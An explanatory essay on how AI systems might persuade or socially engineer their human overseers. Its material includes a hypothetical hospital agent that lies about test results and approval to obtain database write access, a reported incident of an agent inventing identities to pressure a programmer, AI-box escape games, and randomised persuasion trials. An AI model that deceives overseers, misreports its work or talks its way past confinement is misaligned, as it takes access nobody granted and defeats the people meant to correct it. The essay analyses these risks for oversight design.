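# AI persuasion and social engineering of human overseers, and limits on AI communication

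## What would it mean for an AI system to socially engineer its overseers?

An overseer is a person who can limit what an AI system does, such as someone who approves the code it writes, decides which databases it may open, or can switch it off. Social engineering, an older term from computer security, means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or approval that they should withhold. For example, an intruder who phones a help desk, claims to be an employee and gets a new password can enter the network without breaking any software.

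Engineers can surround an AI system with passwords, filters and closed networks, but someone can usually open them, and that person often reads what the system writes. If the system could mislead that person, it would not have to find a flaw in the software.

The concern has become more practical with the spread of agents, AI systems that take many steps towards a goal and can use tools such as a browser, email or code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. Each had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, handle vague instructions, and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or directly on a device, and thirteen ran business workflows. Nearly every tool that agents use is also a communication channel, meaning a route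 by which the system's output can reach a person or another computer. Agents can fill in contact forms through a browser, post in comment threads on code repositories, and message staff through workflow software. Some consumer agents also send email and buy things.

### What overseers control

A deceived overseer gives away something different at each kind of decision.

- Approving code or a release. A reviewer lets a change into a product, or signs off a new model for use outside the company. (An overseer who decides whether an AI system, or something it made, gets through to the outside is a gatekeeper.) A reviewer with a false idea of what the code does puts a flaw, or a hidden function, into software that other people run.
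- Granting access. An administrator hands out accounts, permissions and network connections. Losses here can compound, because a new permission often opens channels to more people and more machines.
- Interpreting results. Someone reads the test scores, the logs and the system's account of its own work, and decides what they mean. A misled reader hands over nothing at that moment, but later decisions rest on the mistake: a dangerous model looks safe, or an unfinished job looks done.
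- Stopping a run. Here the overseer gives away time. The run goes on, along with whatever it was doing.

European law contains a similar list. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The only human weakness the article mentions is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which can arise from the overseer's trust alone. The article does not specifically address output that steers the overseer towards a wrong decision.

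People can approve an AI system's requests out of habit, without being deceived. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. Still, a bad request among so many routine approvals would need little persuasion to get through.

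### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

An AI system that changes an overseer's mind may be doing its job. If an agent shows why a safety test is broken, the overseer ought to listen. Persuasion, broadly, means using communication to change what someone believes or does, and it is hard to say which persuasion is illegitimate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, from manipulation, which gets its result without the person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead describes manipulation as circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *Protecting people from harmful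 manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI model that supplies facts for a health care decision with one that uses fear to push the patient into a bad decision.

The two tests usually agree, but they give different answers when someone sees the tactic and gives in anyway. Suppose an agent sends its twentieth urgent request at two in the morning, and an engineer who knows the messages are wearing her down approves it so that she can sleep. This is hardly manipulation by the first test, because she is fully aware of the tactic, but it is manipulation by the second. The second test seems more useful for oversight, since an exhausted engineer's approval gives the agent the same permission as a deceived engineer's. On this view, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons to weigh. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that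 where to draw the line remains contentious.

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which false beliefs are caused deliberately. Bengio and colleagues define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. When they list it among the capabilities of AI systems, they consider only outputs and their effects and assume nothing about consciousness, which avoids the question of whether an AI system can intend to deceive. This approach also covers some true statements. An agent that reports 37 passed tests and leaves out three failures has written nothing false, but its overseer may still come to believe that the software works. A concealed purpose can also create false beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot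 see.

Akbulut and colleagues do not count two related ideas, coercion and nudging, as manipulation. Coercion takes options away, as a threat does, while nudging rearranges them, as an approval screen does when "yes" is the large button.

These definitions come mostly from work on consumers, and they don't fully fit overseers. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful when the changed belief or behaviour goes against the person's own interest. But an administrator who grants a bad permission may lose nothing personally, while her employer or a stranger is harmed. The term social engineering fits overseers better because it concerns whether the person should have withheld what she gave. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers tricking people into revealing information, and gaining unauthorised access or committing fraud by winning their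 trust. For overseers, it should also cover obtaining approval, because so much control over AI systems depends on it. Impersonation, which means posing as a particular person or an invented one to gain trust, is one means of social engineering, but an agent can also mislead an administrator under its own name.

### A permission, from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has given an agent the job of moving its billing records to a new database. The agent can read a copy of the records, write and test code, and post in the team's chat, but it cannot write to the live database. On Thursday evening its script stops with an error because the last step needs a permission the agent lacks.

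The agent messages Ruth, the administrator who controls access, that the new system has passed all its tests, that the project lead, Tomas, has approved the move, and that write access tonight will save a day of lost invoices. Only the claim about the invoices is true. Three tests have failed, and Tomas has not looked at the work. Ruth knows about the deadline and trusts Tomas, so she grants the access. By morning the live billing system holds records that nobody has checked, and the agent can still change them.

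Bengio and colleagues distinguish between an AI system's access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (the actions it has authority to take). The agent had a channel to Ruth but no permission on the database, and her reply gave it that permission.

If the tests had all passed and Tomas had approved, the same message, word for word, would have been rational persuasion, and Ruth would have been right to agree. She could not have told the two cases apart by reading the message more carefully, only by checking the test log and ringing Tomas.

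The attempt could have failed at several points:

1. At the error. The agent could have stopped and reported that it lacked a permission.
2. At the channel. If the agent could write only to Tomas, or only through a request form that he has to countersign, Ruth would never have received the message.
3. At the check. Ruth could have rung Tomas or opened the log. Asking the agent to confirm would have been worthless, since the answer would come from the same source.
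4. At a second signature. Article 14 has a rule of this type for remote biometric identification: two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. At the hospital, such a rule would have meant misleading two people.
5. At the grant. Ruth could have believed every word and still given access to one table for one hour.
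6. Afterwards. An alert could have prompted someone to withdraw the access, though too late for any records already overwritten.

None of these requires Ruth to tell from the wording that something is wrong. A routine call to Tomas works just as well if she suspects nothing.

Suppose the administrator makes the call and refuses. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. Here the efficacy is zero, but the agent still made the attempt, and a busier administrator might skip the call and agree.

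### Three reasons for the same message

Nothing in the story explains why the agent sent a false message. The possible explanations call for different remedies, but discussions of AI manipulation often fail to distinguish them.

A criminal who wants the billing records could use an AI system to write to Ruth, or plant instructions that the hospital's agent then follows. In both cases the AI system serves a person's aim, so the remedies include blocking that person's accounts and training models to refuse such work. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that people will direct AI systems to undermine human control for other reasons, such as malice, attachment to the systems, or a belief that humans should have less control.

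Or the agent may only be trying to complete the migration. It has a deadline and lacks a permission, and a false statement is the quickest way to get it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a similar case there in July 2026, in which an agent working on a cybersecurity exercise invented identities to pressure an outside programmer into approving malicious code, but the programmer refused.

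The remaining possibility is that the agent would use the access for a purpose nobody gave it, such as altering the records the hospital uses to judge the agent's work. An AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend is misaligned. Training can produce such aims by accident. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers any more correct. Some experts think misaligned AI systems could escape human control altogether, while others find that implausible.

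The last two explanations overlap. The hospital never intended its agent to lie, so an overzealous migration agent is also misaligned under the broad definition in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, which covers any tendency to act against human intentions. The two cases look identical to Ruth, but a practical way to distinguish them is to ask what a clearer instruction would do. If the agent needs the access only for the migration, "do not ask administrators for permissions" may well stop the requests, and cancelling the migration certainly removes the reason for them. If the access serves some other purpose, the agent has a reason to get around the instruction while appearing to obey it.

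Company rules also divide the subject between misuse and misalignment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places harmful manipulation under misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model, and labels its threshold exploratory. Models that might undermine human control come under misalignment, where the first threshold concerns the ability to get around basic oversight and use details about the deployment. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires a finding that deployment safeguards are adequate before external release, but not before internal use. Under misalignment, it also assesses high-risk internal use. Many of a developer's overseers work inside the company, so the manipulation threshold does little to protect them and they depend on the misalignment rules.

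### Overseers and outsiders

Suppose again that Ruth refuses, and the agent then emails the database company's support desk, whose staff have their own access to the system, and asks them to run the script. The support worker who opens the email can run it, but he isn't an overseer, because he has no say over what the agent may do.

Outsiders like the support worker can pay a bill, open an account or accept code into their own project without the agent needing any new permission. They are also less protected than Ruth, whose employer can train her, show her the agent's logs and require a second signature. The support worker has none of these safeguards, and he may not know that an AI system wrote to him. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. The hospital can protect him most directly by limiting whom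 its agent can contact.

The same distinction applies to the evidence. Akbulut and colleagues recruited their 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms. People who meet an unfamiliar AI system in a chat window, with no logs to consult or authority over it, are much more like the support worker than Ruth.

An agent can also influence its overseer through an outsider. If the support worker finds the script convincing and rings Ruth to recommend it, Ruth hears the agent's case from a person with no reason to lie.

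## Why did people come to think an AI could talk its way out of confinement?

People proposed confining dangerous AI systems long before anyone could build one. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that we could confine machines cleverer than ourselves and still use their output safely. Limiting an AI system's contact with the outside world in this way is called containment, or boxing in older texts. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that it would not work. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also allowed them to escape.

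By 2002, a common version of the confinement plan let the AI communicate only by text with its programmers, who would release it once it had convinced them that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a mind far beyond the human level could use the text channel to make the programmers want to release it. People answered that they could always say no. Nobody had such a mind to test, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

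### Five games and no transcripts

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) offered sceptics a bet. He would play the AI and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The sceptic could resolve in advance to believe anything, as firmly as he liked. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed to talk his way out.

The rules seem to leave the AI player little chance of winning. Datawitch, a later gatekeeper, summarises them in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The AI player may lie and may make threats within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking someone into typing the wrong words doesn't count. Gatekeepers must keep talking for the full two hours, but they can be irrational, drop out of character or refuse everything.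 One rule helps the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and within the story it works.

Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both let Yudkowsky out. Yudkowsky later said that people then began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

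Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't. Someone who claimed to be the gatekeeper in the third game wrote that they had gone in determined to ignore the money because they were curious about the methods. The same person doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. The two losses are consistent with that guess, but two games are too few to confirm it.

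The chats remain secret. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that readers would otherwise look at a transcript and decide that they wouldn't have fallen for it. He was probably right, but secrecy leaves doubters with only the players' word. A commenter on Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or might have agreed to report a loss so that people would worry more about AI. Yudkowsky's two defeats are evidence against collusion, since a player who had staged his early wins would have had little reason to expect to win real games.

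### Games by other people

Most later accounts are on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky helped to start. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories in 2013 after an earlier loss. Tuxedage won one as the gatekeeper and the other as the AI, by persuading a player called SoundLogic to release it. The rules for that escape were stricter and barred the gatekeeper from multitasking or answering every message with "k". A third person read the log and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. When readers later asked whether SoundLogic still endorsed the release, SoundLogic thought about it a fair bit and said no, describing the decision as a phase that had lasted a while. Even a temporary change of mind is enough for an AI to escape if its access is hard to take back.

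Tuxedage then lost to two gatekeepers who had each paid $300 to play. Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* lists both sides' forecasts. Alexei, the first gatekeeper, had put the chance of an escape at 2%, and the second, who stayed anonymous, had put it at under 1%. Tuxedage had put it at 90% for the first game and 85% for the second. The gatekeepers were right that they would win, but both said afterwards that they had come close to giving in, and they now thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Those last figures are hard to interpret, and Tuxedage wondered whether the gatekeepers were just rationalising an expensive purchase.

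*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) contains the fullest record of an escape. Pinkgothic, an experienced online role-player who had expected to lose, published the logs with the gatekeeper's consent, although the two had to reconstruct one stretch from memory. The gatekeeper had put the chance of an escape at 0%. He played the head of the project, whose staff trusted his judgement completely, and he controlled the pace for two of the two and a half hours. But he was so absorbed in the part that it was awkward to step outside the story and refuse. One reader found it convincing that other people would let the AI out but insisted that they themselves never would have, which is close to the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted. Another reader still didn't believe the result.

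Datawitch had also thought it impossible to lose, but typed the words that released the AI after about four hours of playing against a housemate, Ra, with no money at stake. By contrast, in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a player called Double describes a plan that failed almost at once. Double sent a long warning about how unpleasant the coming messages would be, but it was a bluff. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged." Double had nothing else prepared and eventually forfeited.

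### What can a game like this show?

Yudkowsky wrote that the games were meant to prove wrong the people who said they couldn't imagine anything an AI could type that would change their minds. One honest win is enough to refute the narrow claim that nobody could ever lose. Alexei, who won, also concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are.

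The games don't show how often an AI system would succeed. The gatekeepers volunteered, many because they were curious about losing. A commenter on Datawitch's account, who had won one of these games, also pointed out that wins by the AI player get written up more than dull games in which the gatekeeper refuses for two hours. Two other commenters there offered to stake at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could get past them, and one predicted that nobody would take the bet.

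It is also unclear which side the artificial setting favours. A real gatekeeper might face a far more capable opponent every working day, and that opponent might be able to escape without the gatekeeper's consent. But the players know that agreeing to release the AI has no real effect, and a real gatekeeper can stop reading, sleep on it or ask a colleague. Raising the stakes is an imperfect fix, because a $5,000 bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when the AI player's argument seems sound, and the gatekeeper in the story has no equivalent reason.

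Better experiments were possible. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, a poster called Arenamontanus wanted a proper study with published transcripts, and perhaps a group guarding the box instead of one person. In the comments on Datawitch's game, someone suggested that a trusted third party could read each log and answer a few set questions, such as whether the players had used a real bribe.

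### From a wager to an argument

The games illustrated the worry, but the scholarly case for it rests on other grounds. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a "leakproof" simulated world that nothing gets out of. He concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that has no effect on us is no use to us, and merely watching it lets information out. People could also give the system more access, and it could offer them cures for diseases or an end to poverty. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, addressed Chalmers's problem by proposing a confinement protocol, though only as something that might delay the harm.

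*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined the oracle, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper considered ways an oracle might gain more control, including manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world until someone releases the oracle. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treated confinement as at best a supplement to giving a system the right aims.

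These writers stress different steps, but the argument they share needs roughly four premises:

1. The system has a reason to want more access than it has.
2. It understands people well enough to work out what would move a gatekeeper.
3. One person's assent is enough to give it that access.
4. It can try many times.

If all four hold, someone will probably let the AI out eventually. Skill and repetition can partly substitute for each other. Chalmers relied on skill, arguing that a system vastly more intelligent than any human could study our psychology and work out what to say to persuade us, perhaps on the first attempt. A moderately persuasive system could also succeed if it had enough conversations.

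People who accept the argument still see some value in containment. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns that people are vulnerable to social engineering by an oracle, or may come to depend on it, but still judges oracles "strictly safer" than AI systems free to act. Chalmers thought containment was more likely to work on early systems than on vastly superhuman ones.

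### A hundred tries

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A gatekeeper holds out against one attempt with probability 0.99 and against a hundred with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading the gatekeeper on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. To keep that chance below 1% over a hundred attempts, the gatekeeper would have to limit the chance per attempt to about one in 10,000. I expect this part of the argument to hold even if no AI system ever becomes a brilliant persuader.

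Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the total could be much lower than 63%. Suppose that one gatekeeper in a hundred would fall for a certain plea and the other ninety-nine never would. The average chance of success is still 1%, but repeating the plea to the same gatekeeper a hundred times doesn't raise it. Failed attempts can also get the system shut down. If each refusal carries a 20% chance that someone recognises the attempt and does so, the total is about 5%, even with unlimited attempts.

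The total could also be higher, because a system may learn from each refusal and gatekeepers get tired. If the chance per attempt rises steadily from 1% to 5% over the hundred attempts, the total is about 95%. Whether people notice failed attempts probably matters most. An open plea for freedom would alarm them, but a request for one more permission looks like any other request, and the gatekeeper learns very little from refusing it.

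If gatekeepers tend to be vulnerable to the same pleas, a hundred of them are less likely to include at least one who yields than a hundred people with unrelated weaknesses would be. But when one does yield, a colleague is more likely to yield too, so requiring several approvers gives less protection.

### Would the system want to get out?

Chalmers concluded only that a vastly superhuman system in communication with us will leave *if it wants to*. People usually expect it to want to because access is useful for almost any goal. Even an oracle might do better with more computing power or some control over which questions people ask it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, makes the more careful claim that some natural goal systems create incentives to tamper with tests, spread copies over the internet or win over the operators.

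One objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give a system a motive to escape. A system that answers questions may have no goal beyond the answer it is giving, and so have no reason to leave confinement.

The reply is that an ordinary task can supply the motive, as the hospital's database migration could for its agent. But this supports only a weaker form of the premise, because such a motive should end with the task. The classic argument depended on a system that would keep trying to get out no matter what people offered it.

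### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Vinge and Chalmers both assumed that a sufficiently superior mind could get what it wanted from us. But persuasion may not keep improving with intelligence the way chess skill does, because it also depends on the listener, who may be stubborn, bored or committed to the opposite view. A commenter on Tuxedage's account of the win over SoundLogic proposed a different test, which was to find a two-year-old who hates you and convince them to eat their vegetables. Adults are far more intelligent than two-year-olds, but that helps surprisingly little with this task.

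Persuasion must have some limit, since nobody supposes that a single typed character could win an AI's release. But the games suggest that some people can be persuaded to release an AI, because human players have already persuaded them within a few hours and without real bribes. Those people would be vulnerable even if an AI could be only slightly more persuasive than the best human.

An AI system may also have more to offer than arguments, so a limit on how persuasive arguments can be would not fully limit its influence. Yudkowsky could only pretend to have cured cancer, but a capable system might produce a real treatment and ask for internet access to improve it. That could be honest persuasion, and accepting might even be the right decision, but the gatekeeper would have to judge whether the offer was what it seemed.

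The objection seems to defeat the claim of near-certain success. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape a virtual world almost certainly would, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had evidence to justify that much confidence about every gatekeeper. The objection is weaker against the version of the claim that relies on many attempts, because that version needs only a small chance of success with each person.

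Colin Hales challenged the second premise differently in 2002. He argued that an AI able to understand its jailer that well would have needed experience of people, and so would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that developers might train a system with outside exposure and then confine it. Chalmers proposed also keeping information about humans away from the system. That remedy is no longer available for today's language models, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing.

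### Why not simply refuse?

The rules of the game allow a gatekeeper to refuse everything, and one who does so can't lose. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers to commit in advance to keeping the AI in, and he thought they should win by default. But the commitment is hard to keep. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat him had planned to steer the talk towards subjects he could ignore, but found himself taking an argument seriously. That gatekeeper came to think that the skills needed to resist had little to do with intelligence.

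The plan that Yudkowsky attacked, to release the AI once it had convinced people that it was safe, has a more basic problem. It depends on a gatekeeper who judges the AI's reasons. Someone who will refuse regardless isn't judging anything and could be replaced by a lock. But a gatekeeper who is open to good reasons is also at some risk of being persuaded by bad ones that resemble them.

The sensible compromise is to refuse some requests outright and judge the rest case by case. A reviewer might consider any answer the system gives but have no power to connect the system to a network. Decivre, another poster in the game-forum thread, noted that therapists often talk to prisoners without holding the keys to their cells.

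Prisons are also evidence against the premise that one person's assent is enough. Arenamontanus observed that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet few get out that way, because a guard who gives in still has to get the prisoner past other guards and may face punishment. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of an AI system's outside links to people who have little or no contact with it. Arenamontanus objected that the system might not need anyone to let it out if someone follows its innocent-looking advice or runs its code on a computer that is already online.

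A gatekeeper could keep an AI from making many attempts to talk its way out by shutting it down at the first suspicious message. Yudkowsky once proposed a harder game of this kind, in which the gatekeeper can end everything at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and the AI player may get only one sentence in first. He hadn't played it, but he gave himself a decent chance against someone who believed that a box could hold a superhuman AI. Instant shutdown would reduce the number of attempts, but it would also end many harmless conversations unless the gatekeeper could tell which messages were attempts.

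As Datawitch remarked, developers connected their chatbots to the internet within months of launching them, without needing to be persuaded. A commenter replied that AI companies still have a kind of gatekeeper, since someone reads what a new model writes in safety tests and decides whether to approve its release. The commenter suspected that many of these employees, like Alexei before his game, were too sure that nothing they read could persuade them to approve the wrong model.

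## How persuasive are AI systems in experiments?

The box games had a handful of players and no comparison group. Researchers have since studied AI persuasion in randomised trials, which assign participants to conditions by chance so that any difference in outcome comes from the condition rather than from the sort of person who chose it. The participants mostly discussed politics, charity, money or health, and none was overseeing an AI system.

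Many of the largest trials come from one government body, the AI Security Institute. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's work, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. The institute found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

### Measuring a change of mind

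The evidence on experts comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments about politics, each participant first answered three questions about a UK policy position, and the answers were averaged into a score from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement). A computer then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI model instructed to persuade by giving information, or a chatbot that kept to a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants answered the same three questions again.

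The neutral chat is there because scores can drift when people answer the same question twice. Suppose that both groups start at an average of 40, and that the people who met a persuader finish at 54 while the others finish at 41. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 13 percentage points. (The real analysis also adjusts for each person's starting score and for the issue.)

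An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. An overseer usually has to say yes or no, which makes the share who change sides more informative than the average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these people would probably have changed sides after any conversation.

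### Against human experts

The table gives each human group's effect compared with the neutral chat, and the AI models' lead over that group, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
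| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts had generous conditions. The debaters, including four world champions, voted on the issues everyone would argue about. They had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them won £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates for humans in the first two experiments exceeded the AI average.

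The AI models' one large advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the models' lead over the debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The slower, shorter AI conversations also contained fewer factual claims, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This does not establish that more claims cause more persuasion, because researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and the slowdown changed length and speed together. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, one of them might be the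 argument that suits the listener, or a long list might look like a strong case.

The models in these experiments persuaded people more by supplying plenty of relevant information than by the expert grasp of human psychology that Chalmers imagined. That is less frightening, but it is still a problem for a reviewer, because an agent can write a twenty-page justification in less time than it takes to read the first paragraph. Limiting the agent's case to one page would be an easy precaution.

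The comparison has some limits. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a trusted friend or doctor might do much better. The last conversations took place in May 2026, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the results don't cover newer models.

### What makes a model more persuasive

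An earlier and larger project had already suggested that facts were the main factor in AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science on 4 December 2025, reports three experiments. They involved nearly 77,000 UK participants and 91,000 dialogues, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The AI Security Institute says researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues.

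Simon (2026) summarises the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Larger models were more persuasive, but further training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size. Instructing a model to pack its answers with information also made it more persuasive. Tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and background, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica political targeting scandal, added little. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model.

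In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen (2025) reported that the institute had deliberately trained small, openly available models to be as persuasive as the leading ones. So poor performance at mathematics or coding doesn't show that a small model is harmless. A developer who never trains for persuasion can still make a model more convincing by training it on people's ratings of answers, as in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite.

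The Science paper's other main finding was that where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate. Accuracy was more mixed in the later work on experts, where some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated as true ones with participants changing their minds and feeling that they had learned a lot.

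This makes it harder to say when persuasion is rational. In principle anyone can check a factual claim, but nobody checks 37 of them in 15 minutes, more than two a minute, while also holding a conversation. A reviewer will learn more about whether an agent's report is sound by checking three randomly chosen claims than by reading the whole report attentively.

### Signing and giving

People might tell a researcher that they agree without doing anything about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, farm animals and child poverty. To count as signing, a participant had to go to a separate web page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates and press the button. The AI models had instructions to get the signature without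 revealing that they were trying to persuade, which was manipulation by Smith and colleagues' definition even when every fact was true.

In the first of two trials, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, a persuasive AI conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral one. In the second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points, which means that about one in five participants signed because of the persuasive conversation. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the institute's review, gives the underlying rates as about 21% and about 40%, and attributes the rise to a study of 14,779 UK adults. That number counts everyone who took part in either trial, but the near doubling comes from the second trial alone.

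The second petition trial compared eight persuasive strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, raising the rate by 23.7 points. Across strategies, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. But with only eight strategies, that result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so it doesn't show that the two effects are unrelated.

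The models changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but they gained signatures mostly among people who already did. This matters for oversight because an overseer who wants a project to succeed and has a deadline to meet resembles those existing supporters. An agent may be able to win her approval without changing her mind, just by prompting her to act on what she already wants.

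In the fourth experiment of the expert series, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. The gap of about 15p is better established than the popular claim that the AI raised donations by three times as much, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI increased both the share of people who donated and the amount donors gave. Nobody tested a slowed-down AI fundraiser, so the reason for the gap is less clear than it is for political opinions.

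### Manipulative tactics and their results

Most of these trials measured influence of any kind, honest or not, but Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically at manipulation. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal in both AI conditions. Its instructions in one condition were to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other to pursue the goal without deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. A third group read information cards instead of talking to the model. All participants then gave a final opinion and made two choices, one involving money, that tested whether they would act on it.

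The cards were as one-sided as the model, so these studies measure how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading biased material. Studies that use a neutral chat as the comparison also include the effect of the facts the AI presents. Effect sizes from the two kinds of study therefore can't be compared directly.

The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour by amounts that varied with the subject and the country. But using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful. One possible reason is that people noticed the cruder tactics and resisted them. Another is that the measure of success included any change of mind after the conversation, and ordinary facts may have caused much of that change. A monitor that counts manipulative phrases in an agent's messages could therefore predict poorly which messages will persuade people. It might flag a clumsy plea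 that would not persuade any administrator but miss a calm paragraph containing one false test result.

### How long the effects last

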